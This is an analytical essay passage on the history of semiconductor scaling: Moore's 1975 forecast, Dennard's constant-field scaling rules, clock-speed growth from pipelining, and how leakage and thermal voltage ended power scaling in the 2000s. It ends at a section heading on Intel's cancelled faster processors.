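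The two remaining contributors, die area and line width, had also behaved much as Moore expected. The largest dies grew slightly more slowly than before 1975, but the difference was within the margin of error. Line widths kept shrinking "almost exactly on the same exponential trend" for 35 years in all. Checking each contributor separately is a more demanding test than checking the final component count, where an unexpectedly fast contributor could have made up for a slow one. Moore was wrong about the tools, however. Manufacturers got below one micrometre with improved optical machines, without electron beams or X-rays.

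DRAM data cast some doubt on the claim that cleverness had run out. Across 43 DRAMs that entered volume production between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 26 months. The trend line explains 76% of the variation between the chips. Finer lines alone, at their old pace, would have doubled density only every 38 months. Because these figures measure density, they exclude the effect of larger dies.

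Something else was therefore still raising density by about 0.15 doublings a year, or roughly sixfold over 17 years. The most likely explanation is more cleverness in design. Moore had based his limit on CCDs, the densest structure available, but the industry went on to build its largest memories with DRAMs. If CCDs could be three or four times as dense as DRAMs, as Amelio expected, then DRAM designers still had a good deal of area to save when CCD memories failed.

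### One law or several

Whether progress slowed in 1975 may depend on which chips are counted. The largest DRAM had about 8,000 components that year and 134 million in 1995, which is 14 doublings in 20 years, or one every 17 months. The average from 64 components in 1965 to 8,000 in 1975 is also one doubling every 17 months, so by these end points the rate did not change. These averages don't show that Moore's other chips from the early 1970s lay close to the line for annual doubling. But the sharp bend exactly in 1975 comes from putting a CCD at the top of the graph and DRAMs after it.

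This supports the sceptical view that Moore's law is a series of different laws with one name. The 1965 version was economic and concerned the cheapest size of chip, whereas the 1975 version described the most complex chips on sale and attributed their growing complexity to technical improvements. In 1977 Robert Noyce, Moore's partner at Intel, reprinted the 1975 graphs in *Science* and *Scientific American*. He labelled the main one as circuit complexity over time, so readers could easily mistake a selection of the most complex chips for a record of chips in general.

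By the early 1980s many people took Moore's law to be about the density of DRAMs. Later they also applied it to processors, and sometimes to their speed. On this view the law survived because people replaced each version at about the time it stopped fitting. Moore had said only that the new rate "might approximate" a doubling every two years, which left the industry free to apply the name "Moore's law" to whatever rate followed.

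That is a fair criticism of the popular law, and it explains why so many incompatible versions circulate. It is less damaging to the 1975 forecast. Moore announced a lower rate before anyone could see it in the data, and he identified which contributor would fail and which would continue. Die areas and line widths followed their old trends for another twenty years, which later definitions of the law could not have caused.

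Industry planning might have made Moore's prediction come true. The Computer History Museum calls the prediction self-fulfilling, and Moore partly agreed in 2006. He wrote that the industry did not explicitly analyse its pace at first. Later, companies noticed a new process generation about every three years and deliberately kept to that pace, and a shared industry roadmap made it a formal goal. Some then tried to get ahead of their competitors, and the interval shortened to two years.

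Companies had a strong reason to keep up. Moore compared the chip business to selling land, at a price that had stayed around a billion dollars an acre. A manufacturer with an older process fits fewer components onto the same area, so its costs are higher and its products are slower.

Competition from Japan increased the pressure. For the 64K generation of DRAMs, most American companies tried new techniques and ran into delays, while Japanese companies adapted their existing 16K designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. A shared delay could postpone a whole generation of memory chips when only a few American manufacturers competed, but now a company that fell behind lost its customers.

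Planning and competition can explain why finer lines kept arriving on schedule and later arrived faster, but they don't explain the slowdown well. If companies had been working towards Moore's published forecasts, they would have aimed to double every year until 1980, as both the 1965 trend and the 1975 revision implied. By Moore's measure, growth fell below that rate immediately. The deliberate effort to keep pace also seems to have grown over time, so it is more relevant to the 1990s than to the late 1970s.

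Moore used the same approach in a 1995 speech, with less success. He looked for the next contributor to progress that would run out and chose money. A typical piece of manufacturing equipment had cost about $12,000 in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million. The newer equipment handled no more wafers per hour, although each wafer had 16 times the area. Manufacturers had offset rising costs by improving yields and using their equipment more fully, but he thought that, as with cleverness, little room remained. He expected "financial realities" to increasingly set the rate of progress. He also could not see how conventional optics would work for lines finer than 0.18 micrometres.

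Moore gave no new growth rate, so there is no number to check. But process generations came more quickly in the following decade, and by the time of his 2006 account Intel was bringing a 0.09-micrometre process into production while the industry still relied on optical machines. In 1975 Moore could estimate from a chip's layout how much wasted area was left, but in 1995 he had to judge what engineers might still invent, with no comparable way to measure it.

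## 1974 to 2000: smaller transistors that were also faster

Moore's 1975 breakdown explains how many components fit on a chip, but not how fast they run or how hot they get. Robert Dennard's group at IBM was working on speed and heat in the same years. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) showed that shrinking a transistor's dimensions and voltages together makes it faster without producing more heat per unit area.

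The work began as an attempt to make memory cheaper. Dennard's manager, Critchlow, recalls in *MOSFET Scaling* (1999) that in 1970 IBM wanted a memory chip that could replace its fastest disks, at a thousandth of a cent per bit. Main memory then cost about a thousand times as much. To reach that price, the group needed features of about one micrometre, a fifth of the usual size. They decided to scale down a transistor they already understood rather than design such a small one from scratch. They reasoned that if the electric fields inside it stayed the same, the small transistor would be as reliable as the large one. Dennard and his colleague Fritz Gaensslen derived the full set of rules within a few days.

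### Keeping the electric field constant

In this type of transistor, a MOSFET, the gate sits on a thin layer of insulator above the silicon. A voltage on the gate draws charge to the silicon's surface and forms a conducting channel between two regions called the source and the drain.

The drain is surrounded by a zone with almost no mobile charge. If the channel is shortened and nothing else changes, this zone reaches into the silicon that the gate is supposed to control, and the transistor turns on at too low a gate voltage. The width of the zone is roughly proportional to the square root of the ratio of voltage to doping, the concentration of added atoms such as boron.

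Dennard and colleagues therefore divided every dimension, including the thickness of the insulator, by a factor k, and together with this divided every voltage by k and multiplied the doping by k. Voltage divided by doping then falls by a factor of k², so the zone narrows by k, in proportion to everything else. The electric field, which is voltage divided by distance, does not change, so electrons move at the same speed but have a shorter distance to cover.

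The current through the transistor follows from its shape and voltages:

current ∝ (channel width ÷ channel length) × (1 ÷ insulator thickness) × voltage²

The ratio of width to length stays the same. The thinner insulator multiplies the current by k and the lower voltage divides it by k², so the current is divided by k. Capacitance, the charge a part stores per volt, is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness. Area is divided by k² and thickness by k, so capacitance is also divided by k.

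A circuit switches once the current has moved enough charge to change the voltage:

delay = capacitance × voltage ÷ current

All three quantities on the right fall by k, so the delay does too, and the circuit can run k times as fast. Its switching power is proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × frequency

which changes by (1/k) × (1/k²) × k, or 1/k². Each circuit also takes up 1/k² of its former area, so power density stays constant.

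| Quantity | Changes by | One generation, k = 1.4 | The 1974 test, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions and voltages | 1/k | 0.71 | 0.2 |
| Current | 1/k | 0.71 | 0.2 |
| Capacitance | 1/k | 0.71 | 0.2 |
| Delay | 1/k | 0.71 | 0.2 |
| Energy per switching event | 1/k³ | 0.36 | 0.008 |
| Power per circuit | 1/k² | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| Circuits per unit area | k² | 1.96 | 25 |
| Power density | 1 | 1 | 1 |

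To test the rules, the group built transistors with insulators 100 and 20 nanometres thick. When they plotted the small transistor's current against its voltage on scales five times finer, the curves closely matched those of the large one. The threshold voltage, at which a transistor turns on, also fell by a factor of five. They thought the exact match in current was partly luck, because they were unsure of the channel lengths and more accurate measurements showed that charge moved about 10% less easily in the more heavily doped silicon.

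Dennard later recalled that people laughed when he told a 1972 conference that the design needed a 20-nanometre insulator, because many engineers thought 100 nanometres was near the practical limit. In the 1974 paper, the group fired doping atoms into the silicon as a beam of ions, which controlled the atoms' depth well enough to allow a 35-nanometre insulator. In 1975 they described a working 8-kilobit memory chip with its dimensions scaled down from 3.75 to 1.25 micrometres, which Critchlow says had a major impact on IBM and many others in the industry.

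The scaling rules had two exceptions. The first, which Dennard and his colleagues noted, is that transistors do not turn off more sharply as they shrink. This became important once voltages were low. The second is that wires do not get faster. A wire's cross-section falls by a factor of k² but its length only by k, so its resistance rises by k. This cancels the fall in its capacitance, and a signal takes as long to travel along the shorter wire as it did along the original.

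Manufacturers compensated by making wires taller than the rules prescribed, adding layers of wiring and eventually switching from aluminium to copper. In *Circuits and Interconnects In Aggressively Scaled CMOS*, Horowitz (2000) calculated that with such measures, wires that shortened as their circuits shrank would roughly keep pace with the transistors, but wires of a fixed length, such as those that cross a whole chip, would fall behind by a factor of two every generation.

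### One process generation under the rules

Suppose a processor has 10 million transistors on one square centimetre, runs at 100 megahertz and 3.3 volts, and uses 20 watts. A new process with k = 1.4 reduces the voltage to about 2.4 volts. The same design now takes up half a square centimetre, runs at 140 megahertz and uses about 10 watts. If the manufacturer fills the other half with more circuits, the chip has nearly 20 million transistors at 140 megahertz, still uses 20 watts, and can perform about 2.7 times as many switching events per second.

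Intel's processors provide a fairly direct test of the scaling rules, because the company often moved an existing design to a new process. *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling* (Borkar, 1999) found that density doubled in these cases, as the rules predict. Power also followed the rules, falling if the voltage had fallen with the dimensions and staying the same if it had not. Entirely new designs packed their logic transistors less densely than the doubling trend implied. Borkar suspected that design teams lacked the resources to lay out such complex chips as tightly, and ruled out more complicated wiring patterns as the cause.

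### Fifteen years at 5 volts

For much of the period, manufacturers did not reduce voltages. The first MOSFET chips ran on 10 to 20 volts. In the early 1970s, customers wanted MOSFET chips to work alongside an older family of logic chips that used 5 volts, so manufacturers adopted 5 volts and kept it for at least 15 years while they repeatedly shrank the transistors.

Critchlow gives several reasons for staying at 5 volts. Companies had invested heavily in 5-volt parts, and connecting them to lower-voltage chips was awkward. A higher voltage also allowed a longer channel for the same speed. Small errors in channel length then mattered less, so speed varied less from chip to chip.

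Keeping the voltage constant was also attractive because a higher voltage drives more current. In theory, dividing only the dimensions by k makes circuits k² times as fast. Real transistors gained much less, because electrons reach a top speed in a strong enough electric field. The table compares one generation under each assumption. Its last column follows Borkar, who credits constant-voltage scaling with no more speed than Dennard's rules give.

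| One generation, k = 1.4 | Voltage falls with dimensions | Constant voltage, ideal | Constant voltage, electrons at top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric field | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Speed | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Power per circuit | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Power density | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

At constant voltage, power density at least doubled with each generation in which designers used the full increase in speed. The stronger electric fields could also damage the insulator.

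The industry could keep doing this for so long partly because it switched from nMOS to CMOS circuits. In the late 1970s most large chips used nMOS, in which current flows through a logic gate for as long as its output is low, even if nothing is switching. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues report in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that the power of these chips rose from about a watt to more than 10 watts. CMOS circuits pair two opposite kinds of transistor so that one blocks the current whenever the other conducts. Current then flows mainly during switching, for roughly a twentieth of each clock cycle. A CMOS processor used about a tenth of the power of a similar nMOS one.

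Engineers had known about CMOS since 1963, but most chips switched to it only in the 1980s, when heat became a serious problem. The power saving then allowed about four more generations at 5 volts, as line widths shrank from 2 micrometres to 0.5. According to the last column of the table, a fourfold shrink at constant voltage raises power density 16-fold, so a tenfold power saving would offset most of that increase. Once every chip used CMOS, the industry could not repeat this gain by switching again.

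During the long period at 5 volts, manufacturers ignored half of Dennard's rules, yet component counts grew quickly through the 1970s and 1980s. This was possible because early chips ran far below the limits of cooling, and CMOS then restored some of the margin. Over several decades, though, the common claim that Moore's law depended on Dennard scaling is right. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) argues that without constant power density, adding more transistors would eventually have melted the chip.

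Voltages began to fall in the early to mid-1990s, when heat and reliability had become limiting problems and makers of portable equipment wanted longer battery life. Horowitz and colleagues find that supply voltage then fell in proportion to line width, at about 10 volts per micrometre, from 5 volts at 0.5 micrometres to about 1.3 volts at 0.13.

In *CPU DB*, a paper on a database of 790 processors, Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues find that voltage fell more slowly, roughly with the square root of line width. Mark Horowitz is an author of both papers, and much of the difference comes from the starting point. The database analysis starts at 3.3 volts and 0.6 micrometres, so it leaves out the first cut, from 5 volts. Even in the more favourable account, voltages were high by Dennard's standard. The scaled-down transistor of 1974 was designed for 3 volts with a one-micrometre channel, about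 a third as many volts per micrometre as in that account.

### Why chips still got hotter

Power density rose about 30-fold between the mid-1980s and the early 2000s, according to Horowitz and colleagues. Borkar noted that by the 0.6-micrometre generation, processors already gave off more heat per square centimetre than the coil of a hot plate.

Danowitz and colleagues give the figures that explain the rise. Between Intel's 80386 of 1985 and its Pentium 4, line width shrank 16-fold, supply voltage fell about fourfold and clock frequency rose 200-fold. Capacitance per unit area rose 16-fold because it grows as dimensions shrink.

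| | Capacitance per unit area | Voltage² | Frequency | Power density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennard's rules, k = 16 | × 16 | ÷ 256 | × 16 | × 1 |
| 80386 to Pentium 4 | × 16 | ÷ 16 | × 200 | × 200 |

The industry departed from the rules in two ways. Voltage fell fourfold instead of 16-fold, which raised power density by a factor of 16. Frequency rose 200-fold instead of 16-fold, which raised it by another factor of 12.5 and should have brought the total increase to 200-fold. The measured increase was about 32-fold, so designers must have cut power density about sixfold in other ways, for example by stopping the clock signal to idle parts of the chip.

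Horowitz and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the techniques designers used to increase performance. That explanation fits the years after voltages began to fall, but over the whole period the high voltage contributed slightly more than the high frequency.

Even with voltages falling 30% per generation, power density would have kept rising in the late 1990s. Borkar found that the capacitance a processor switched per unit area grew by 30% to 35% per generation and that frequency doubled. Together, these changes increase power density by at least 27% per generation (1.3 × 0.7² × 2 ≈ 1.27). Dies were also growing by about 25%, so total chip power rose by around 60%.

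### Two sources of clock growth

Dennard's rules predict about 40% more speed per generation, but clock frequency doubled each generation. To explain the rest of the increase, engineers needed a way to measure the effect of a processor's design separately from the speed of its transistors.

They used the delay of an inverter, the simplest logic gate, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. The standard measure is the time an inverter takes to switch when its output drives four copies of itself, a load called a fan-out of four, or FO4. Horowitz puts this delay at about 360 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per micrometre of gate length. A smaller process shortens the delays of inverters and other logic circuits by nearly the same proportion. A clock cycle measured in inverter delays therefore shows how much logic a signal passes through in one cycle, whatever the process.

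A processor running at 33 megahertz, for example, has a cycle of about 30 nanoseconds. In a one-micrometre process, each inverter delay is 0.36 nanoseconds, so the cycle is 84 inverter delays. If designers move the same processor to a half-micrometre process, the clock can run at 66 megahertz, but the cycle is still 84 inverter delays. If they rearrange the logic so that each cycle needs only 42, the clock speed can double with the same transistors.

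Designers reduced the logic per cycle mostly by pipelining. They divided the work on each instruction into stages, with one stage per clock cycle, so that the processor could work on several instructions at once. Shorter stages allow a faster clock. The 80386 had two stages, and a later version of the Pentium 4 had more than 30. Engineers also found faster circuits for the logic, including adders that did more of their work in parallel.

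In *The Optimal Logic Depth Per Pipeline Stage is 6 to 8 FO4*, Hrishikesh, Jouppi and colleagues applied the measure to seven generations of Intel processors. Frequency rose from 33 megahertz in 1990 to 2 gigahertz in 2002, while the clock cycle shrank from 84 inverter delays to 12. Horowitz had found the same pattern per generation two years earlier, and Critchlow made a rougher estimate for a longer period.

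| Source | Period | Clock growth | From faster transistors | From everything else | Transistors' share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz | One generation | 2-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold | 50% |
| Hrishikesh and colleagues | 1990–2002 | 60-fold | 8-fold | 7-fold | 52% |
| Critchlow | 25 years to about 2000 | 3,000-fold | 100-fold | 30-fold | 58% |

The three estimates agree fairly well, although Critchlow's "everything else" also includes the change to CMOS. Agarwal, Hrishikesh and colleagues report in *Clock Rate versus IPC* that each source added 15% to 20% a year during the 1990s. Borkar checked whether designers had instead gained speed by using oversized transistors, and found that average transistor size had fallen by about 30% per generation, as expected. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that without the second source, processors in about 2012 would have run at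 only about 500 megahertz.

Transistors could keep getting faster for as long as scaling continued, but the amount of logic in each clock cycle could not shrink indefinitely. Each pipeline stage has to store its result before the next one begins, and the clock signal reaches different parts of the chip at slightly different times. Hrishikesh and colleagues estimated this overhead at 1.8 inverter delays per cycle, however little work the stage does.

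Long pipelines also waste work. A processor often has to guess which instructions come next, and after a wrong guess it must throw away the work it has started and refill the pipeline. In the group's simulations of a simple processor, reducing the useful work per stage from 10 inverter delays to 6 raised the clock frequency by 50% but performance by only about 9%.

For programs that work mainly with whole numbers, they found that the best cycle was 7.8 inverter delays, with 6 for useful work and 1.8 for overhead. Shortening the cycle from 12 delays to 7.8 would give about 0.6 of a doubling in clock speed. Shorter cycles had added 2.8 doublings every 12 years, so at that pace the remaining gain would be used up in less than three years.

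Agarwal and colleagues give a stricter limit. An instruction often needs the result of the one immediately before it, so an addition should finish within a single cycle, and the fastest 64-bit adder they knew of took 5.5 inverter delays. Shortening the cycle to that length, with no allowance for overhead, would have taken about five years from 2002. Engineers could measure how much improvement remained, as with Moore's cleverness factor in 1975.

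### David House's 18 months

House's 18-month figure, which combines growth in the number of components with growth in speed, dates from about 1975. Semiconductor Engineering notes that Moore never formally agreed to it. According to an archived Wikipedia article on Moore's law, House expected performance to double every 18 months with no increase in power.

These accounts are second-hand, but Dennard's rules give the same number. New process generations arrived about every three years at the time, and each made transistors about 1.4 times as fast, so speed doubled every six years. If the number of components doubles every two years, multiplying the two gains gives House's figure.

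At constant power density, a chip's total power stays constant only if the die stays the same size. If finer lines double density only every three years, manufacturers need larger dies or tighter layouts to double the component count every two. If they rely on larger dies alone, die area must double every six years, and at constant power density total power doubles with it.

House's rate was about right for processors in the 1990s, but faster clocks contributed much more than his formula assumes, and additional transistors much less. Agarwal and colleagues put the growth in performance at 50% to 60% a year, which is a doubling every 18 to 21 months. Most of this came from clock frequency, which grew about 40% a year, while House's formula implies one doubling every six years. After adjusting for differences in manufacturing process, Danowitz and colleagues found that performance rose with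 the transistor count to the power of 0.37, so doubling the transistors in a design made it only about 29% faster.

The 18-month figure may also have come from memory chips. Flamm points out that from the mid-1970s a new generation of DRAMs arrived every three years with four times as many bits as the last. Capacity therefore doubled every 18 months, without counting any gain in speed. The two explanations may have reinforced each other, since people in either part of the industry would have found 18 months plausible.

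### New generations every two years

New process generations arrived about every three years in the 1970s and 1980s, then every two years from the mid-1990s, according to Bohr's *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper* (2007). If each generation delivers the same improvement, the shorter interval raises all the yearly rates of improvement.

| Ideal growth under Dennard's rules | Three-year generations | Two-year generations |
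|---|---|---|
| Density, per year | 26% | 41% |
| Transistor speed, per year | 12% | 19% |
| Density, over ten years | 10-fold | 32-fold |
| Transistor speed, over ten years | 3.2-fold | 5.7-fold |

The older pace is close to the one Moore measured in 1975, when finer lines were doubling density every 38 months. The shrinking of lines, an important contributor to Moore's law, thus kept a steady rate for more than 30 years and then sped up by half.

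The exact date when the two-year cycle began is less certain. Danowitz and colleagues describe intervals of two to three years up to the 0.13-micrometre generation, and a regular two-year cycle only after that. But Intel's processors went from 1 micrometre in 1990 to 0.13 in 2002. That is about six standard steps in 12 years, an average of about two years per step, over a period that began before the mid-1990s.

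Economists noticed a change in semiconductor prices at about the same time. Dale Jorgenson identified an "inflection point" after which they fell faster. According to *Product Introductions and Price Measures for Microprocessor Chips in the 1990s*, Intel's microprocessors contributed most to this shift. One possible reason is that better lithography equipment allowed Intel to introduce new products more often.

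Prices are an imperfect measure of technical progress because they also depend on profit margins. Suppose a chip costs $40 to make and sells for $100. A year later, an equally capable chip costs $28 to make and sells for $56. The price has fallen 44%, but the cost only 30%. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, found that Intel's margins on microprocessors shrank substantially, so the price data alone would exaggerate the acceleration.

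*Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress* (Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel, 2006) separated the effects of costs and margins on prices. Both contributed to the changes in price, and costs began to fall faster in the mid-1990s, probably because the technology was advancing faster. This supports the engineers' account with a different kind of data, although the paper also found that the fall in prices had slowed again since 2001.

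With the faster cycle, manufacturers also reached low voltages sooner. If each generation cuts voltage by 30%, going from 5 volts to 1.3 takes just under four generations, or about 11 years at the old pace and seven and a half at the new one. Manufacturers who started cutting in the mid-1990s therefore reached 1.3 volts in the early 2000s, when leakage current was making further cuts difficult.

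## 2000 to 2007: why clock speeds and power scaling stopped

Supply voltages became hard to lower because Dennard's rules require the threshold voltage to fall with them, and each cut in threshold voltage lets more current leak through transistors that should be off. Eventually, further cuts would have added more leakage power than they saved in switching. Transistors kept shrinking, but each new generation produced more heat per unit area at full speed, and in 2004 Intel dropped its plans for much faster clocks.

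### Why a transistor never quite turns off

A transistor controls current by raising and lowering an energy barrier between its source and its drain. If all the electrons had the same energy, a slightly higher barrier would stop them completely. Heat spreads their energies out, however, so a few always have enough to cross. The National Research Council explains that the share of electrons above a given energy falls off exponentially, at a rate set by the temperature. Engineers express this spread as a voltage:

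thermal voltage = kT/q = Boltzmann's constant × absolute temperature ÷ charge of an electron

The thermal voltage is about 26 millivolts at room temperature. It depends only on temperature and two constants of nature, Boltzmann's constant and the electron's charge, so shrinking a transistor does not change it. Smaller transistors therefore do not turn off more sharply, an exception to scaling that Dennard's group had noted in 1974.

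When the gate is at zero volts, the current that still flows is

leakage current = I₀ × e^(−threshold voltage ÷ (α × thermal voltage))

I₀ is about one microampere per micrometre of transistor width. The factor α, about 1.3, accounts for the gate's imperfect control of the barrier. In a chip running at 100°C, the thermal voltage is about 32 millivolts. Leakage then rises tenfold each time the threshold voltage falls by about 100 millivolts (1.3 × 32 × 2.3, where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of ten).

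Suppose a chip has 100 million transistors, each one micrometre wide, and runs at 1 volt. At a threshold voltage of around 800 millivolts, which was once typical, the chip would leak about a millionth of a watt. At 400 millivolts it would leak 10,000 times as much, but still only a hundredth of a watt. At 200 millivolts it would leak 1 watt, and at 100 millivolts 10 watts. Manufacturers could therefore lower the threshold voltage for decades while adding very little leakage power, but the last few reductions added much more.

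In *The High-k Solution* (Bohr, Chau and colleagues, 2007), four Intel engineers write that for many years each new generation of transistors supplied about 30% more current when on but leaked about three times as much when off. If leakage starts at 0.1% of the power a chip uses for switching and triples every generation, it reaches only 2.7% after three generations but 24% after five.

Cooling a chip should ease the limit set by the thermal voltage. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, report on test circuits designed to run at −50°C. Running at −50°C instead of 100°C lowers the absolute temperature, and so the thermal voltage, by 40%. The threshold and supply voltages can then also fall by 40% without extra leakage, which should cut switching energy by a factor of about 2.8. The measured improvement was about 2.5-fold.

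The agreement is partly luck, because electrons also move more easily through cold silicon, but the experiment still supports the explanation. Refrigeration is not a practical remedy for most computers, however. The National Research Council found that its power use and cost usually far exceed the gains.

### Threshold voltage becomes a compromise

Manufacturers could have kept the threshold voltage fixed and continued to lower the supply voltage. This would have saved switching energy, which is proportional to the square of the supply voltage. But the current through a transistor is roughly proportional to the difference between the two voltages, so the circuit slows down as the supply voltage approaches the threshold.

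With a threshold of 0.3 volts, for example, lowering the supply from 1.2 volts to 0.6 cuts switching energy by three quarters and speed by a third. Lowering it again to 0.4 volts reduces speed to a third of the original. Circuits can also run below the threshold voltage, on leakage current alone. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that such circuits use half as much energy per operation as an efficient low-voltage machine but run 100 to 1,000 times more slowly.

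The alternative is to lower the supply and threshold voltages in proportion, as Dennard's rules require. In the same approximation, this keeps the speed of a given circuit constant. The table applies this to a hypothetical chip that uses 60 watts for switching at 1.2 volts and leaks 1 ampere at a threshold of 0.3 volts.

| Supply voltage | Threshold voltage | Switching power | Leakage power | Total |
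|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 V | 0.30 V | 60 W | 1 W | 61 W |
| 1.0 V | 0.25 V | 42 W | 3 W | 45 W |
| 0.8 V | 0.20 V | 27 W | 8 W | 35 W |
| 0.6 V | 0.15 V | 15 W | 19 W | 34 W |
| 0.4 V | 0.10 V | 7 W | 40 W | 47 W |

The first voltage cuts save a lot of power, but the last one adds 13 watts. The chip's total power at this speed is lowest somewhere between 0.8 and 0.6 volts.

Horowitz and colleagues concluded that threshold voltage no longer shrank on schedule and was instead set by optimisation. Energy use is lowest when raising the threshold slightly further would save only as much leakage energy as it would add in switching energy to recover the lost speed. Leakage is then about 30% of active power, but total energy changes by less than 10% when leakage is anywhere between 20% and 100% of active power. The heavy leakage of fast chips in these years was therefore largely deliberate, because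 avoiding it would have required a higher supply voltage and used more power overall.

Their calculations for a 90-nanometre inverter at 80°C also show that the best threshold voltage does not follow the supply voltage down.

| Supply voltage | Best threshold voltage | Energy cost of a little more speed (0.55 V = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 V | 182 mV | 61 |
| 0.85 V | 183 mV | 25 |
| 0.70 V | 189 mV | 6 |
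| 0.55 V | 321 mV | 1 |

As the supply voltage falls, the best threshold voltage rises, whereas under Dennard's rules both would fall. The last column shows why the fastest processors wasted so much energy. At 1 volt, a small increase in speed takes about 60 times as much energy as the same increase at 0.55 volts.

The optimum also depends on how much of the time the chip is active. A chip that works 1% of the time leaks current for the other 99% unless its designers can disconnect idle parts. For such a chip, Horowitz and colleagues put the best threshold voltage about 160 millivolts higher. The supply voltage must then rise by roughly 40% to maintain speed, which doubles the energy of each operation.

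Manufacturing variation pushed voltages higher still. Dennard, Cai and Kumar report a tenfold spread in leakage, equivalent to about 100 millivolts of threshold voltage. Designers had to set thresholds high enough to keep the leakiest chips within limits and supply enough voltage for the slowest ones. Without that spread, chips could have used half as much energy per operation at the same speed. Better manufacturing could therefore have delayed the end of power scaling, but it would not have changed the thermal voltage.

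According to the same paper, fast processors reached the optimum at the 90-nanometre generation, with supply voltages of 1 to 1.2 volts. Lowering both voltages again in the next generation would have increased total power for the same performance.

### Insulators five atoms thick

Dennard's rules also require the insulator under the gate to get thinner as the transistor shrinks. *MOS Scaling*, by three Intel engineers (Thompson, Packan and Bohr), found that for about two decades the channels in Intel's transistors had stayed roughly 45 times as long as the insulator was thick. If the channel gets shorter but the insulator does not get thinner, the gate loses some control over the channel and more current leaks from source to drain.

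By the 90-nanometre generation, the silicon dioxide insulator was 1.2 nanometres thick, or about five layers of atoms. Intel did not make it any thinner for the 65-nanometre generation, according to the engineers' article in IEEE Spectrum. Another full step under Dennard's rules would have reduced it to less than 0.9 nanometres, or between three and four layers.

The difficulty was a quantum effect called tunnelling. An electron without enough energy to get over a barrier has a small chance of appearing on the other side, and the chance grows steeply as the barrier gets thinner. As a result, current leaks between the gate and the channel even when the transistor isn't switching.

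Thompson and colleagues put the practical limit at about 1.6 nanometres, the thickness at which this current equals the leakage from source to drain. Manufacturers went thinner, presumably because the leakage from source to drain had also grown, which made them willing to accept more through the gate.

Unlike the limit set by the thermal voltage, this problem could be solved by changing the insulator material. The gate's control of the channel depends on capacitance, which is proportional to the insulator's dielectric constant divided by its thickness. If a material has a dielectric constant five times that of silicon dioxide, a layer 6 nanometres thick provides the same capacitance as 1.2 nanometres of silicon dioxide, and far fewer electrons tunnel through it. Engineers call such materials "high-k", after a symbol for the dielectric constant.

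Intel (2003) announced that it had identified suitable materials, and its 45-nanometre processors of 2007 used an insulator based on hafnium. Vibrations in the new insulator disturbed the current in the channel, so the company also had to replace the silicon gate with a metal one, whose denser electrons screened out the vibrations. Intel (2007) reported that leakage through the gate fell more than tenfold.

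The new materials did much less to reduce leakage from source to drain, which still depended on the thermal voltage. Intel offered a choice between over 20% more current when the transistor was on and at least five times less of this leakage. AnandTech describes the second option as a comparison at the previous generation's speed. At 100 millivolts for each factor of ten, a fivefold reduction is equivalent to raising the threshold voltage by about 70 millivolts. If leakage kept tripling every generation, it would return to its old level in about one and a half generations.

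Intel's figures for switching power also suggest that voltage scaling did not resume. Intel reported a reduction of about 30%, which AnandTech attributes to the lower capacitance of smaller transistors. A standard scaling step with k = 1.4 reduces capacitance by 29%. Under Dennard's rules, voltage would also have fallen, reducing switching energy by 64% in total.

### Scaling at constant voltage

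Dennard, Cai and Kumar worked out what would happen if manufacturers kept shrinking transistors without lowering the voltage. If dimensions shrink by a factor of k, capacitance is divided by k. Switching energy is proportional to capacitance × voltage², so at constant voltage it is also divided by k, instead of by k³ as under the 1974 rules. For the rest of the calculation, they assume that circuits still get k times as fast:

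power per circuit = switching energy × frequency ∝ (1/k) × k = 1

power density = power per circuit × circuits per unit area ∝ 1 × k² = k²

With k = 1.4, power density doubles in one generation and quadruples in two. The current per unit of wire cross-section rises by the same factor, and very dense currents gradually move the metal atoms and damage the wires. Leakage per circuit grows by a factor of k even if the threshold voltage is unchanged, so the threshold should rise by about 15 millivolts per generation to keep leakage and switching power in balance.

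The industry had coped with a similar problem for 15 years while chips ran at 5 volts, but by 2004 fast chips had little spare cooling capacity left, and manufacturers had no new way to save power comparable to the switch to CMOS. The National Research Council puts the physical limit for cooling a processor with air at about 130 watts, and approaching that limit requires large metal heat sinks and dedicated fans. The council found that by the early 2000s processor power had reached levels that were difficult to handle cheaply, and began to level off.

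The next table shows the choices for a manufacturer that doubles the number of circuits on a die of the same size. It counts switching power only.

| One generation, k = 1.4 | Supply voltage | Clock frequency | Chip power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennard's rules | × 0.71 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Constant voltage, full speed | × 1 | × 1.4 | × 2 |
| Constant voltage, same clock | × 1 | × 1 | × 1.4 |
| Constant voltage, same power | × 1 | × 0.71 | × 1 |
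| Slightly lower voltage, same clock | × 0.85 | × 1 | × 1 |

At constant voltage, a chip that uses all the new circuits at the old clock frequency needs 40% more power. The last row shows a more attractive option, which is to cut the voltage by about 15%. The lower voltage slows the circuits, but smaller transistors are faster, so these effects can roughly cancel out. Horowitz and colleagues listed two other ways to avoid using more power. Designers could leave more of the circuits idle at any moment or make the die smaller.

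Dennard, Cai and Kumar were somewhat more hopeful about speed. They projected that between the 65- and 32-nanometre generations, a modest voltage reduction would allow four times as many processors on a chip at the same total power, each about 32% faster, compared with 96% under the 1974 rules. Even the smaller gain required manufacturers to control variation in threshold voltage.

Transistors could still switch faster with each generation, but power consumption stopped clock speeds from rising. Intel demonstrated a Pentium 4 running at 4.7 gigahertz in 2002, according to AnandTech, but never sold one that fast.

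### Intel cancels its faster processors

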